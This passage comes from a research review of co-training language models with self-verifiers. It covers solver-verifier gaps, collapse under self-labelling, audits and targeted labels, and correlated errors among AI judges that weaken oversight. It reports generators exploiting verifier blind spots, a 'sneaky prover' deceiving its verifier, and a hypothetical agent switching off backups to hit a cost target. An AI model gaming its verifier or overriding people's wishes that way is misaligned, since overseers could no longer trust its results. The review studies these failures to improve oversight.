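Song and colleagues tested whether the gap lasts by training Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics over several rounds. In each round, a model filtered its answers by its own verdicts and was then trained on the ones it kept. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for every model size. With a cruder check, based only on the probability the model gave to the word "Correct", the 7-billion-parameter model's gap was nearly gone after one round.

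In the first round, the two smaller models improved by more than their gap because training also taught them to put their answers in the required format. Someone who only compared accuracy before and after training would have credited the verifier with that part of the improvement too.

The answers also became less varied. Over the rounds, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers was right rose for small $k$ and fell for large $k$. The 7-billion-parameter model had become more reliable overall but had lost some of its rare correct answers. This loss disappeared when Song and colleagues filtered with true labels instead. It remained with a fixed 72-billion-parameter verifier, because that verifier approved some wrong answers and the model then concentrated on them.

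This is strong evidence that a model soon stops gaining from its existing ability to check solutions. It is weaker evidence about co-training, because Song's models trained only on solutions and their checking changed only as a side effect. A method that gives the verifier new labels in every round has a source of improvement that these models lacked. AlphaZero, for example, gets such labels from game results.

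### Logic puzzles with and without true labels

In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) studied how close a model trained only on its own verdicts can come to performing as well as one trained on true labels. They used puzzles in which some people always tell the truth, others always lie, and the model must work out who is which from what they say. The team, mostly from Google, trained Gemma 3 models mainly on puzzles with two or three people and tested them on puzzles with up to eight.

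The model wrote eight solutions to each puzzle and judged each solution 16 times. In the basic version, a solution counted as right if at least 60% of the verdicts approved it and as wrong if at least 60% rejected it. Training with DPO then raised the probability of the solutions counted as right relative to those counted as wrong. The table gives the accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter model, in percent.

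| Training | Own verdicts | True labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0 | 31.0 |
| One round | 40.7 | 46.6 |
| One round, with revised solutions | 42.2 | – |
| Three rounds | 44.1 | – |
| Two stages, small puzzles and then larger ones | 44.8 | 53.3 |

Self-trained versions score below versions trained on true labels with the same schedule, by 5.9 points after one round and 8.5 after two stages. Qi and colleagues report a shortfall of 8 to 13 points because they compare every self-trained version with the two-stage version trained on true labels, which reached 53.3%.

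The gains shrank quickly, from 9.7 points in the first round to 2.6 in the second and 0.8 in the third. The last two figures are optimistic because each comes from the best of four approval thresholds. In the third round, the other three thresholds gave 40.4% to 42.6%, all below the second round's 43.3%. Using true labels instead of the model's own in the third round raised accuracy to 52.6%. The model could evidently still learn from these puzzles, so the quality of its own labels caused the plateau.

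The second round added far less than the first, even though the verifier had become more accurate. On 100 solutions, half of them right, the model's verdict accuracy rose from 55% to 72% after the first round, and its false acceptances fell from 42% to 18%. Because the solutions were evenly split, base rates can't explain the improvement. A more accurate verifier may still improve the generator little if its correct verdicts are mostly about solutions that the generator has already learned to prefer.

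The model also kept producing correct solutions for a verifier to choose from. With 32 attempts per puzzle, it found the right answer at least once on 78.0% of puzzles before training and 78.8% after three rounds. Guessing inflates these figures, since a puzzle with five people has only 32 possible answers. Guessing helps much less on MATH-500, where the model scored 78.3% with one attempt after three rounds and 94.0% with 32. A perfect verifier choosing among those 32 attempts would have raised the score by almost 16 points. The gains faded even though the model's solutions stayed varied, which they did not in Song's experiment.

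The 12-billion-parameter model did much better. It started at 47.5% and reached 52.8% when trained on its own verdicts, compared with 53.6% when trained on true labels. This version used revision, in which the verifier explains what is wrong, the generator rewrites its solution, and training favours an accepted rewrite over the rejected original. Revision helps only when the model corrects more solutions than it spoils. In a sample of 100 solutions from the 4-billion-parameter model, one revision step corrected 27 wrong solutions and spoiled 12 right ones. The 1-billion-parameter model spoiled nearly as many as it corrected, and revision did not improve it.

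The near-match at 12 billion parameters comes from a single round of training. It shows that a capable model can label its own solutions well once, but not whether its advantage would last through a second or third round. The result also depends on the model family. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 17.3% to 19.4% when trained on its own verdicts, but to 30.6% when trained on true labels.

### A model of how the gap closes

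Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe shrinking gains like these with two equations:

$$\frac{dU_s}{dt} = -\alpha E, \qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt} = -\beta E$$

$U_s$ is the model's uncertainty about the answers it writes as a solver, and $U_v$ is its uncertainty about the answers it picks as a verifier. Lower values are better. $E$ is the pressure to improve, which grows with the gap between $U_s$ and $U_v$. The solver and verifier respond to this pressure at rates $\alpha$ and $\beta$, respectively.

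In the simplest case, $E$ equals the gap $G = U_s - U_v$. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

$$\frac{dG}{dt} = -(\alpha-\beta)\,G, \qquad G(t) = G_0\,e^{-(\alpha-\beta)t}$$

so the gap shrinks exponentially. Over the whole of training $E$ adds up to $G_0/(\alpha-\beta)$, and the solver improves by $\alpha$ times that amount:

$$U_s(\infty) = U_s(0) - \frac{\alpha\,G_0}{\alpha-\beta}$$

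Suppose the solver starts at 1.0, the verifier at 0.9, and $\alpha$ is 2.

| Verifier's rate $\beta$ | Solver's final uncertainty | Time for the gap to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.69 |
| 1.5 | 0.6 | 1.39 |

If the verifier never improves, the solver catches up with it at 0.9 (lower is better) and stops improving. If the verifier improves half as fast as the solver, the solver catches up at 0.8. If it improves three quarters as fast, the solver catches up at 0.6. A verifier that improves faster therefore keeps its advantage longer and lets the solver improve further, which is the main theoretical argument for training the verifier.

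The equations assume that $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$. If the two were equal, the gap would stay at 0.1 and the solver would improve forever, and if $\beta$ were larger, the gap would grow. The model therefore assumes that the verifier's advantage declines, and is used to calculate how much the solver improves in the meantime. In the fuller version, $E$ is approximately $kG - b$, so the gap levels off at $b/k$, which need not be zero. A verifier could then keep an advantage that no longer improves the solver.

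Sun and colleagues fitted exponential curves to ten passes of self-training. For Phi-4-mini on two sets of mathematics problems, the curves explained more than 90% of the variation in uncertainty. This is modest support, because many formulas can fit ten points on a smooth curve that levels off. The models trained only on selected answers, so the experiment does not test what happens to $\beta$ when a verifier is trained separately.

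A more basic limitation is that $U$, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to an answer, measures confidence rather than correctness. The verifier's choice depends heavily on the same probability. It discards answers to which the model gave low scores, then picks the one with the highest probability for its length. If the model became more and more certain of a wrong answer, both uncertainties would fall just as they do when it learns the right one, so the equations can't detect joint drift. In the experiments, Phi-4-mini's accuracy on its training problems from MATH did rise, from 30.3% to 45.1%, but measuring that gain required the answer key.

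### What each case measured

The next table covers the training methods from the earlier sections.

| Case | What the researchers tracked | Checked against | Gap over several rounds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Final network's strength with and without search | Game results | No, end only |
| OpenAI's prover–verifier game | Effort needed to fool each round's verifier, and its success at picking correct solutions from a half-wrong set | Answer key | Partly |
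| RL Tango | Verdict accuracy during training, on a simple task | Labels from a program | No |
| RISE | Verdict accuracy after training | Answer key | No |
| CURE | Gain from choosing among 16 programs | Trusted tests | Before and after only |
| ReVeal | Share of valid tests during training | Reference solutions | No |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | Quality of the final model's proofs | Experts | No |
| *CoVerRL* | Share of wrong answers that the filter removed during training | Answers withheld from training | No |
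| *Soft-SVeRL* | Generator's accuracy over 400 steps | Exact rules | No |
| Chen and Pan | Judge's ranking of fixed image pairs, and its agreement with a panel on current images | Prepared pairs and outside scorers | No |

None of these papers tracked the gap on current outputs through successive rounds. CURE comes closest. The gap widened in both of its models. A rough relative gap, calculated from average scores, also rose, from 9% to 17% in the smaller model and from 15% to 20% in the larger one. So training both roles can increase the verifier's advantage while the generator improves, at least when trusted tests supply the labels. But two measurements can't show whether the advantage was still growing when training stopped or had already begun to shrink.

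*CoVerRL* reports a similar pair of measurements for a model trained without access to correct answers. Letting Qwen2.5-7B check and correct its own solutions to MATH-500 added 1.3 points before training and 2.8 points afterwards. This gain also depends on how well the model rewrites a rejected solution, so it does not measure the verifier alone.

### An adequate test

A good test would be to save the generator and the verifier after every round, then pair each saved generator with each saved verifier. Song and colleagues paired models of different sizes in this way, and found that the gap grew with the verifier's size and shrank with the generator's. Pairing models from different rounds of a single training run would show whether the gap shrank because the verifier got worse or because the generator's outputs became harder to check.

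For example, suppose the gap is 20 points for the first pair and 10 for the last. The verifier may still have improved. If the last verifier has a gap of 28 points on the first generator's answers, and the first verifier has a gap of only 4 on the last generator's, then the verifier has improved on both sets of answers, but the generator's progress has reduced the gap by more.

The verifier in every pair should choose from the same number of answers, because a good verifier usually gains more when it has more answers to choose from. The results should include the gap, the relative gap, the gap a perfect verifier would have, and separate error rates for correct and wrong answers. If the perfect verifier's gap is large and the real gap is near zero, the generator is producing correct answers but the verifier can't find them. If both are near zero, even a perfect verifier would gain almost nothing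 by choosing among the generator's answers.

The labels have to come from a source that neither model trained on and cover new answers from every round. *Soft-SVeRL* argues that in self-verification, the verifier has to be reliable on what the current generator writes, so accuracy on a held-out set is not enough. For proofs or essays, experts would have to grade new work after each round without knowing which round it came from.

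The test also needs many questions. If the verifier's choices are right 80% of the time, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points with 500 questions and 0.6 with 5,000. Using the same questions in every round reduces the noise, but a drop in the gap from 4 points to 2 would still be hard to detect on a typical benchmark of a few hundred problems.

Finally, the test needs a comparison run with a good frozen verifier that has had as much training as the co-trained verifier gets in total. Most of the experiments described earlier froze a weak or barely trained verifier. Both runs should use several random seeds and continue well after accuracy levels off, since a collapse like the one Shafayat and colleagues saw may come only after several hundred updates.

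## How much outside evidence keeps both sides accurate

Co-training is only worthwhile if limited outside evidence is enough, because someone who could label every answer correctly would not need a verifier. It therefore matters how far training can progress without any outside evidence.

Moya and colleagues study a fixed verifier that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones, and rewards both equally. Its verdicts can't show whether any accepted answers are wrong. They prove that no correction based only on those verdicts is guaranteed to make accepted errors rarer without making correct answers rarer too.

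The proof compares two possible worlds in which the verifier accepts the same two answers, A and B. Only A is right in the first world, and only B is right in the second. The rewards and updates are the same in both worlds, so any correction computed from them is too. A correction that makes B rarer therefore reduces errors in the first world but suppresses a correct answer in the second. Collecting more verdicts doesn't help, and neither does the KL penalty, which depends only on the model and the verifier.

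This rules out a guarantee, but training without outside evidence can still succeed. Voting often works because a pretrained model's most common answer is often right, though the training record can't confirm this for a given question. The theorem covers only a fixed verifier, but the argument should extend to a verifier that learns from its own verdicts or the generator's votes, since those verdicts and votes would also be the same in both worlds.

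### Auditing some of the accepted answers

An audit reveals whether an accepted answer is correct. Moya and colleagues use audits to lower the probability of answers found to be wrong, and they adjust this correction so that it doesn't change how fast overall acceptance grows. The correction therefore moves probability from accepted errors to accepted correct answers. If acceptance stays at 80% of all answers and accepted errors fall from 40% to 30%, accepted correct answers must rise from 40% to 50%.

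One test of the method used a task in which a small model, Qwen2-0.5B, replaces a sequence of digits according to given rules. The verifier checks only the last two digits. Each prompt includes a hint with the correct last two digits and wrong digits before them, so copying the hint earns full reward. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing every accepted answer raised the share of correct answers to 97.2%, and auditing a random quarter of them raised it to 95.2%.

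The result for a quarter is encouraging, but this task has one dominant error, so each audit of a copied hint also helps against all the others. The theory assumes that the audits cover every accepted error, and even then it only limits the share of accepted answers that are wrong, $q$:

$$q(t) \le e^{-\lambda\kappa t}\,q(0) + \frac{D}{4\lambda\kappa}\left(1-e^{-\lambda\kappa t}\right)$$

Here $D$ is the greatest pressure towards errors that the verifier's reward creates, and $\lambda\kappa$ is the strength of the correction. If $D$ is 0.4 and $\lambda\kappa$ is 1, the limit settles at 10%, and doubling the correction halves the limit to 5%. The audits have to continue as long as the reward favours errors.

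Audits work less well when errors are more varied. In one experiment reviewed by Gupta and Joshi, researchers retrained a judge on short strings that had fooled it. Its false acceptances during training fell from an average of 655 to 42, and they no longer caused collapses. But a new search found other strings that fooled the retrained judges 9–31% of the time.

The verifier's error rate doesn't predict how much auditing a run needs. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, found that verifiers with different patterns of error can delay learning, make it plateau or make it collapse, and that neither the overall error rate nor $J$ predicts which. According to Gupta and Joshi, the team also replaced the flawed verifier with an exact one at regular intervals. Using the exact verifier every tenth step was enough to turn a plateau into a delay, but preventing a collapse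 required it every second step. Even then, the generator kept producing the text that triggered the error.

### Labels for a fifth of the questions

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, ask which questions to label when the rest of the training relies on majority votes. They first confirmed that wrong majority votes cause the collapse. When they used the answer key to remove questions whose majority vote was wrong, training stayed stable.

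They measure the value of a label by how much it would change the update:

$$\text{gap} = \|A - \tilde A\|$$

The two terms are the lists of GRPO advantages under the true label and under the vote. Suppose four of eight attempts give the wrong answer 15, three give the right answer 12, and one gives another wrong answer. Since 15 wins the vote, those four attempts get an advantage of 1 and the others get −1. Under the true label, the three attempts that gave 12 would get 1.29 and the other five −0.77, so the gap is 5.33. If no attempt had found 12, the true advantages would all be zero and the gap would be 2.83. A label would then prevent a harmful update but give the model nothing to learn from. If the vote is right, the gap is zero and the label doesn't change the update.

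In the simplest case, where each attempt affects the weights equally and independently, the cosine of the angle between the two updates is $1 - \text{gap}^2/2G$ for $G$ attempts. In the first example the cosine is −0.77, so training on the vote moves the model in a direction mostly opposite to training on the true label.

Calculating the gap requires the label, so the CARE method predicts the gap instead. One small network estimates whether the vote is right, using the lengths of the attempts, the spread of their answers and the model's internal activations. If the vote looks doubtful, a second network estimates how many of the minority answers are correct. CARE keeps the most reliable votes, requests labels for the questions with the largest predicted gaps, and drops the rest. Each new label also trains the two networks, so they adapt to the generator's current answers.

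The table shows average accuracy in percent on six mathematics benchmarks. The methods in the three middle columns have labels for 20% of the questions. "Largest true gap" uses the answer key to choose the best questions to label.

| Parameters | Votes only | Random choice | Largest true gap | CARE | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 23.2 | 22.9 | 22.8 | 25.7 | 26.7 |
| 4 billion | 32.0 | 32.2 | 35.0 | 37.1 | 41.1 |
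| 8 billion | 36.5 | 35.5 | 39.5 | 43.6 | 44.6 |

Randomly chosen labels made almost no difference, and most of those runs still collapsed. The scores probably come from each run's best checkpoint, so they don't show how far accuracy fell afterwards.

Gupta and Joshi conclude that labels prevent collapse when the labelled questions are targeted but not when they are chosen at random. Targeting is only part of the explanation, because CARE also drops doubtful votes, while the random and largest-gap methods train on votes for the other 80% of questions. In the smallest model, labelling the questions with the largest true gaps was no better than labelling random ones. Training on the labelled fifth alone also worked better than adding the votes. The wrong votes evidently did more harm than the right ones did good, so a method with few outside labels needs a way to identify which of the labels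 it generates should be discarded.

### Asking people when the reward stops tracking progress

In *Scaling Verification for Self-Improvement in Embodied Reasoning*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) request human help only when the judge seems to be failing. Their system, VeriFine, trains an 8-billion-parameter model to explain and plan driving decisions. The judge is Claude Opus 5 with a detailed marking scheme, and a 2-billion-parameter model trained to imitate the judge supplies the rewards.

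A second, fixed judge compares the driving model's explanations with human annotations for 2,134 scenes. VeriFine tracks whether this anchored score has stopped improving, and how far its latest change differs from the change in the judge's reward:

$$G_t = |\Delta R_t - \Delta P_t|$$

If the reward $R$ rises by six points and the anchored score $P$ rises by one, $G$ is 5. Chen and Pan's image method uses a similar trigger, but it compares two versions of the judge. It could therefore miss an error that both versions share.

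Once triggered, VeriFine selects uncertain, inconsistent or important cases from the newest model's outputs. People score these cases, and Claude revises the marking scheme until its scores match theirs as closely as possible. Claude then shows people the remaining disagreements, which they can settle in favor of either score. The first two rounds used 612 scenes.

The judge became outdated quickly. After the first round, its scores correlated with human scores at 0.72 on that round's test scenes, but at only 0.07 on the harder scenes selected later. After the second round, the correlation on the harder scenes was 0.74. On a separate set of 2,772 test scenes, the fixed judge's score for the driving model rose from 60.6 to 67.3, 70.6 and 71.6 over three rounds. Each round trained a new model from the same starting point with the same budget, so the later gains came from better judging and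 better training scenes rather than longer training.

The total human effort is more than 612 scenes, because the trigger also needs the annotated anchor scenes. People may also change their earlier scores after seeing the judge's reasons. This can correct human mistakes, but it also lets the judge influence its own labels, so they are not strictly an anchor.

### Reference solutions and exact rewards from other tasks

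A verifier can learn more from a full solution than from a final answer. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan give a copy of the verifier a reference solution to each problem, so it can find errors by comparison. For example, if an attempt divides both sides of an equation by $x$ and loses the solution $x = 0$, the reference makes the missing solution easy to notice. The verifier learns to reproduce this copy's criticism without seeing the reference. It trains on text it writes itself and is also rewarded for correct verdicts.

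One test used problems that Qwen3-8B could solve, but in fewer than 20% of attempts. After up to 20 rounds of criticism and revision, the model solved 27.4% of them with the trained verifier and 20.6% with an untrained one. On the hardest set of science questions, it solved 21.0% with the trained verifier and 2.1% with the untrained one. Training the verifier only on verdicts helped much less.

The references seem to matter most when the verifier is guiding revisions. When a generator trained on its own criticism, with rewards for correct final answers but no reference solutions, its first-attempt accuracy rose from 23.7% to 29.8%. Training with criticism from the reference-taught verifier raised it to 31.2%. The difference was larger after 20 rounds of revision, when accuracy was 39.4% with self-criticism and 43.3% with the verifier's criticism. But a reference shows only one way to reach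 the answer, so a verifier taught this way might criticize valid solutions that take another.

The technical report for *Kimi K2* (2025), a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes using tasks with verifiable rewards to improve the model's judgment on open-ended ones. The model critiques its own responses to open-ended requests by comparing them against written criteria. Training keeps updating this critic on the model's current answers to the verifiable tasks, in the hope that its better judgment carries over. This could correct a general habit, such as approving confident but faulty reasoning, but not the critic's misjudgments of what makes an essay good, because the verifiable tasks don't test that.

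### What a proof checker certifies

Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. Its kernel, a small program, checks that a proof establishes a formal statement. Someone still has to make sure that the statement means what the original problem meant. For example, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 for natural numbers, so a careless translation can change a problem without causing an error. A statement can also have contradictory assumptions, such as that a number is both greater than 3 and less than 2, and any conclusion follows from those.

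Mistakes in formal statements are common even in published benchmarks. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automated checks on five widely used Lean benchmarks and their variants and reported 4,833 findings. They certified 398 of these by machine, including statements with counterexamples and vacuous theorems. Some defects raised the scores of theorem-proving models and others lowered them.

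People can carefully check the formal translation of a single important theorem. A sceptical mathematician then has to read only the formal statement and its definitions, not every step of the proof. But training a model requires thousands of translated problems, too many for people to check that carefully.

*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used Lean in training, with automatic translation. The model answers each question eight times, and a separate system tries to prove the most common answer. If the proof succeeds, the attempts that gave that answer earn the reward. The system approved 88.0% of correct answers, but only 84.5% of the answers it approved were correct. Lean's kernel checks proofs exactly, so the errors came from other steps, such as translation. When a language model judged the answers instead, 75.9% of those it approved were correct.

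The next table gives average scores in percent on nine benchmarks. The two middle columns differ only in what happens when there is no proof.

| Model | Vote only | Lean, no reward without proof | JURY-RL | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 32.6 | 33.5 | 35.4 | 35.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 30.9 | 30.6 | 31.9 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.4 | 43.2 | 43.9 | 43.9 |

JURY-RL performs almost as well as training on the answer key, but the proofs don't explain all of its lead over voting. When it finds no proof, it penalises the most common answer slightly and rewards the others according to their popularity. Suppose four attempts give 15, two give 12, one gives 7 and one gives 9. After GRPO's normalisation, each attempt that gave 12 has an advantage of 1.46, compared with −0.04 for 15 and −1.37 for 7 and 9. The method therefore reinforces 12, which has no proof either. If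 15 was right and the proof search failed, it rewards a wrong answer.

Another comparison suggests that small differences in these scores mean little. Chen and colleagues tested a version that rewards the most common answer even without a proof. As described, it gives the same rewards as plain voting, but it scored 4.4 points lower on the smaller Qwen model and 7.3 points lower on the larger one. Either the runs differed in some other way or the results vary a lot from run to run.

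An outside check can help even when it is much less reliable than Lean. Gupta and Joshi describe how *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* used a tool whose approvals were right only 25–39% of the time. Giving approved answers extra weight in the vote beat ordinary voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but using the same approvals as a strict filter made results worse.

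### Which errors to look for first

When labels are scarce, it helps to know which verifier errors do the most damage. Arunkumar and colleagues could measure this because they knew the exact reward for their task, explaining access-control decisions. Before training, they counted how often each of several flawed verifiers preferred the worse of two explanations, a rate they call *selection error*. They also recorded whether each verifier scored explanations too high or too low on average.

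In their main set of runs, the accuracy lost to a flawed verifier was roughly

$$\text{damage} \approx \beta\, s\, u$$

where $s$ is the selection error and $u$ is the share of updates in which the rewards differed within a group. The constant $\beta$ was 1.81 for generous verifiers and 0.77 for harsh ones. With $s$ = 0.2 and $u$ = 0.6, a generous verifier would cost 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1 and a harsh one 0.09. Arunkumar and colleagues explain the difference by what the generator can do about each error. It can learn to produce more of what a generous verifier overrates, while a harsh verifier mostly wastes good answers.

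The constants were much lower in a second implementation, 0.57 and 0.18, so the formula can't be used to predict the size of the damage elsewhere. Generous verifiers still did more harm per ranking error than harsh ones, by an estimated factor of about three, though it could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 10. A harsh verifier can do as much total damage if it makes enough mistakes. One with heavy random noise reduced the final score to 0.641, close to the 0.667 and 0.639 from two runs with the generous verifier that rewarded padded explanations.

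A verifier that gave the wrong scores but mostly ranked explanations correctly did little harm. For example, a language-model judge with a selection error of 0.09 produced a final score of 0.865, compared with 0.871 for the exact reward. This was a single run, and all the experiments used small models, but the result suggests using labels to compare answers rather than to calibrate the judge's scores. If labels are scarce, it makes sense to start by labeling the answers that the verifier approves.

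### Comparing the methods

| Method | Outside evidence | What it corrects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits by Moya and colleagues | Correctness labels for a quarter or more of accepted answers | Wrong answers that the verifier accepts | Kinds of error that no audit has found |
| CARE | Final answers for 20% of questions | The most harmful wrong votes | Wrong votes that look reliable |
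| VeriFine | Human scores for 612 scenes, and 2,134 annotated scenes | The judge's errors on the current model's outputs | Failures that the annotated scenes don't cover |
| Self-trained verification | A full solution to each training problem | Vague or mistaken criticism | Merits of solutions unlike the reference |
| Kimi K2's critic | Exact rewards on checkable tasks | General errors of judgment | Errors specific to open-ended tasks |
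| JURY-RL | One attempted Lean proof per question | Popular wrong answers | Mistranslated problems, and correct answers without a proof |

The quantities in the second column can't be compared directly, because a final answer takes far less work to provide than a full solution or an expert's judgment of a driving scene. The evidence is also collected at different times. A verifier can learn what a good answer looks like from the gold examples in *Soft-SVeRL* or the expert scores in DeepSeekMath-V2's early rounds, but these can't cover errors that appear only later. CARE and VeriFine select what to label from the generator's current outputs, so their evidence can change as the generator does.

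## Can a self-verifier replace an independent overseer?

An overseer has to check whether a model's answers are correct and whether the model does what people want, even when doing something else would earn it more reward. Suppose a company asks an AI agent to cut its cloud-computing bill by 30%, and the agent meets that target by switching off the backups, which the company would never have agreed to.

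Researchers have tested co-training almost entirely on correctness. The checklists in *Soft-SVeRL* and the doctors' criteria in HealthBench come closer to measuring intent, because they describe what a user or a doctor would want from an answer. OpenAI's sneaky prover earned reward by deceiving its verifier, but only about arithmetic. None of the co-training experiments tests whether a verifier would object to an action that earned reward but went against people's wishes.

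### The case for substitution

An independent overseer is of little use if it can't understand the work it checks, and strong models' errors are hard for other verifiers to catch. A verifier trained alongside the generator trains on the generator's current mistakes and can improve as the generator does.

A self-verifier also takes little enough compute to run many times. DeepSeekMath-V2 checks a proof 64 times, more than any panel of mathematicians would, and its automatic labels eventually replaced human ones. Skill at proving seems to help too, since Kong and colleagues found that better provers tend to reject more of the flawed proofs.

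These are good reasons to use a self-verifier, but whether it can be the only check depends on which errors it misses and whether another checker would miss the same ones.

### What another check adds

Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of wrong answers. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of them. In general, the share that both miss is

$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the miss rate of each checker and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses. With a correlation of 0.5, both miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5% of wrong answers. In other words, once one checker has missed an error, the other misses it 55% of the time instead of 10%.

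The formula also covers one verifier that checks the same answer twice. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* models repeated checks by giving each wrong answer its own probability of approval. For example, a verifier might check 950 wrong answers, always approve 50 that fall in a blind spot, and approve each of the other 900 with a probability of 5%. One check then misses 10% of the errors, and the correlation between two checks is again 0.5.

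| Checks that must all approve | Wrong answers approved | If the checks were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 95 |
| 2 | 52 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 50 | 1 |
| 64 | 50 | Practically none |

The first three checks remove nearly all the random misses, so the other 61 add almost nothing. If the generator also wrote 950 correct answers and the verifier approves them all, 5% of the approved answers are wrong no matter how many times the verifier checks.

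Real blind spots are probably less sharply defined, but extra checks still become less useful. In one of the paper's examples, half the answers are wrong, the verifier approves 30% of the wrong ones on average, and the correlation is 0.3. After ten checks, 1.8% of the approved answers are wrong, about 3,000 times the share expected if the checks were independent. Later checks contribute little because the errors that survive are the ones that tend to fool this verifier. Extra checks eventually make the approved set worse if correct answers that nearly always pass are rarer than wrong answers that do.

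Training a model on its verifier's approval makes the errors the verifier misses more common. If the model and verifier share weights, this training can also change the verifier, as in Chen and Pan's image experiment.

Estimating the correlation takes only two verdicts on each of a set of wrong answers, but someone has to establish that the answers are wrong. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) tested a method that estimates a verifier's false acceptance rate from its repeated verdicts. This method can't detect an error that the verifier accepts every time, since the verdicts look the same as they would for a correct answer. The estimate was too low in all eight set-ups with Qwen models, by 16 to 31 percentage points.

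### Do models favour their own answers?

Models may have some blind spots specific to their own work. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* cites a study of 14 open models that, on average, missed 64.5% of their errors when checking their own work, although they caught the same errors when they came from an outside source.

The best-known early evidence comes from *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), in which GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 compared summaries of news articles. The models favoured their own summaries by more than human ratings justified, and GPT-4 identified its own with 73.5% accuracy. After fine-tuning, the models that were better at recognising their own summaries also favoured them more strongly.

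Because the quality of a summary is partly a matter of taste, *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) uses requirements that a program can check. It divides the rate at which a judge marks failed requirements as met in its own outputs by the same rate for unrelated models' outputs. On programming tests, the ratio was about 1 for Gemma 3 27B, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20 for GPT-5, which was also the most accurate judge. On IFEval, most ratios were only slightly above 1. The ratio doesn't adjust for how subtle each model's bugs are, and GPT-5's may be harder to spot.

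Controlling for question difficulty removes much of judges' apparent favouritism towards their own answers. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) took questions on which a judge had given the worse of two answers, then replaced its answer with a similarly inferior one from another model. A judge that merely struggles with the question should choose its own inferior answer about as often as the replacement. On a reading test, Llama 3.1 8B favoured other models' wrong answers slightly more than its own. Gemma 2 9B, tested on general requests, still favoured its own inferior answers by 22.9 percentage points. Only about half of the earlier findings that the researchers rechecked remained statistically significant.

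A self-verifier may accept a wrong answer because it favours its own output or because it is uncertain about a hard question, and the remedy depends on the cause. Using a different judge can avoid the favouritism, but a judge of similar ability may well be uncertain about the same question.

A judge can also become more lenient because of where an action appears in the conversation. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had models rate actions either in a fresh conversation or immediately after taking them. The ratings separated working code from faulty code almost perfectly in a fresh conversation (AUC 0.99), but less well when the model wrote and rated the code in one reply (0.89). Only telling a model that it had written something made little difference.

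The bias toward leniency was much weaker when models rated actions they hadn't generated, so a test on a fixed set of examples can miss it. Having the model rate its work in a fresh conversation is an easy remedy, but it doesn't fix any blind spots in the weights. DeepSeekMath-V2's generator assesses its proof in the same reply, which is riskier, though training against a separate verifier may counteract the leniency.

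### How separate are separate models?

One alternative to self-verification is to use a verifier from another developer. Lu and colleagues found that verifiers were most useful on answers from other model families. Models that were better at solving problems approved more of the wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer of those from other families.

Models from different developers learn from similar data and make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. More accurate models agreed on more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. A judge that makes the same mistake as the generator will mark the wrong answer as correct.

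Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) report in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjusting for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was right more often on a multiple-choice version of the questions. Across 130 models, more capable models made more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues consider this a safety risk because people will rely more on AI oversight as errors become harder to find.

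Newer models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had judges choose the better of two responses. If $n$ judges have an average error correlation of $\rho$, their votes carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent votes. The table shows results on 400 pairs of responses.

| Judges | Average accuracy (%) | Error correlation | Independent votes | Majority-vote accuracy (%) |
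|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66 | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5 |
| Three Gemini models | 87 | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2 |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3 |
| Six leading and five small open models | 78 | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5 |

Three leading models from three companies shared so many errors that together they were worth only 1.4 independent votes. A leading model and a small open one shared far fewer errors, with a correlation of 0.07. But the group with the most independent errors didn't have the most accurate majority vote, because the small models were often wrong.

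Mistakes in the reference labels could explain part of the high correlation, since good judges will all disagree with a wrong label. If 3% of the labels were wrong and three judges, each with 92% measured accuracy, otherwise erred independently, their apparent errors would still correlate at about 0.36.

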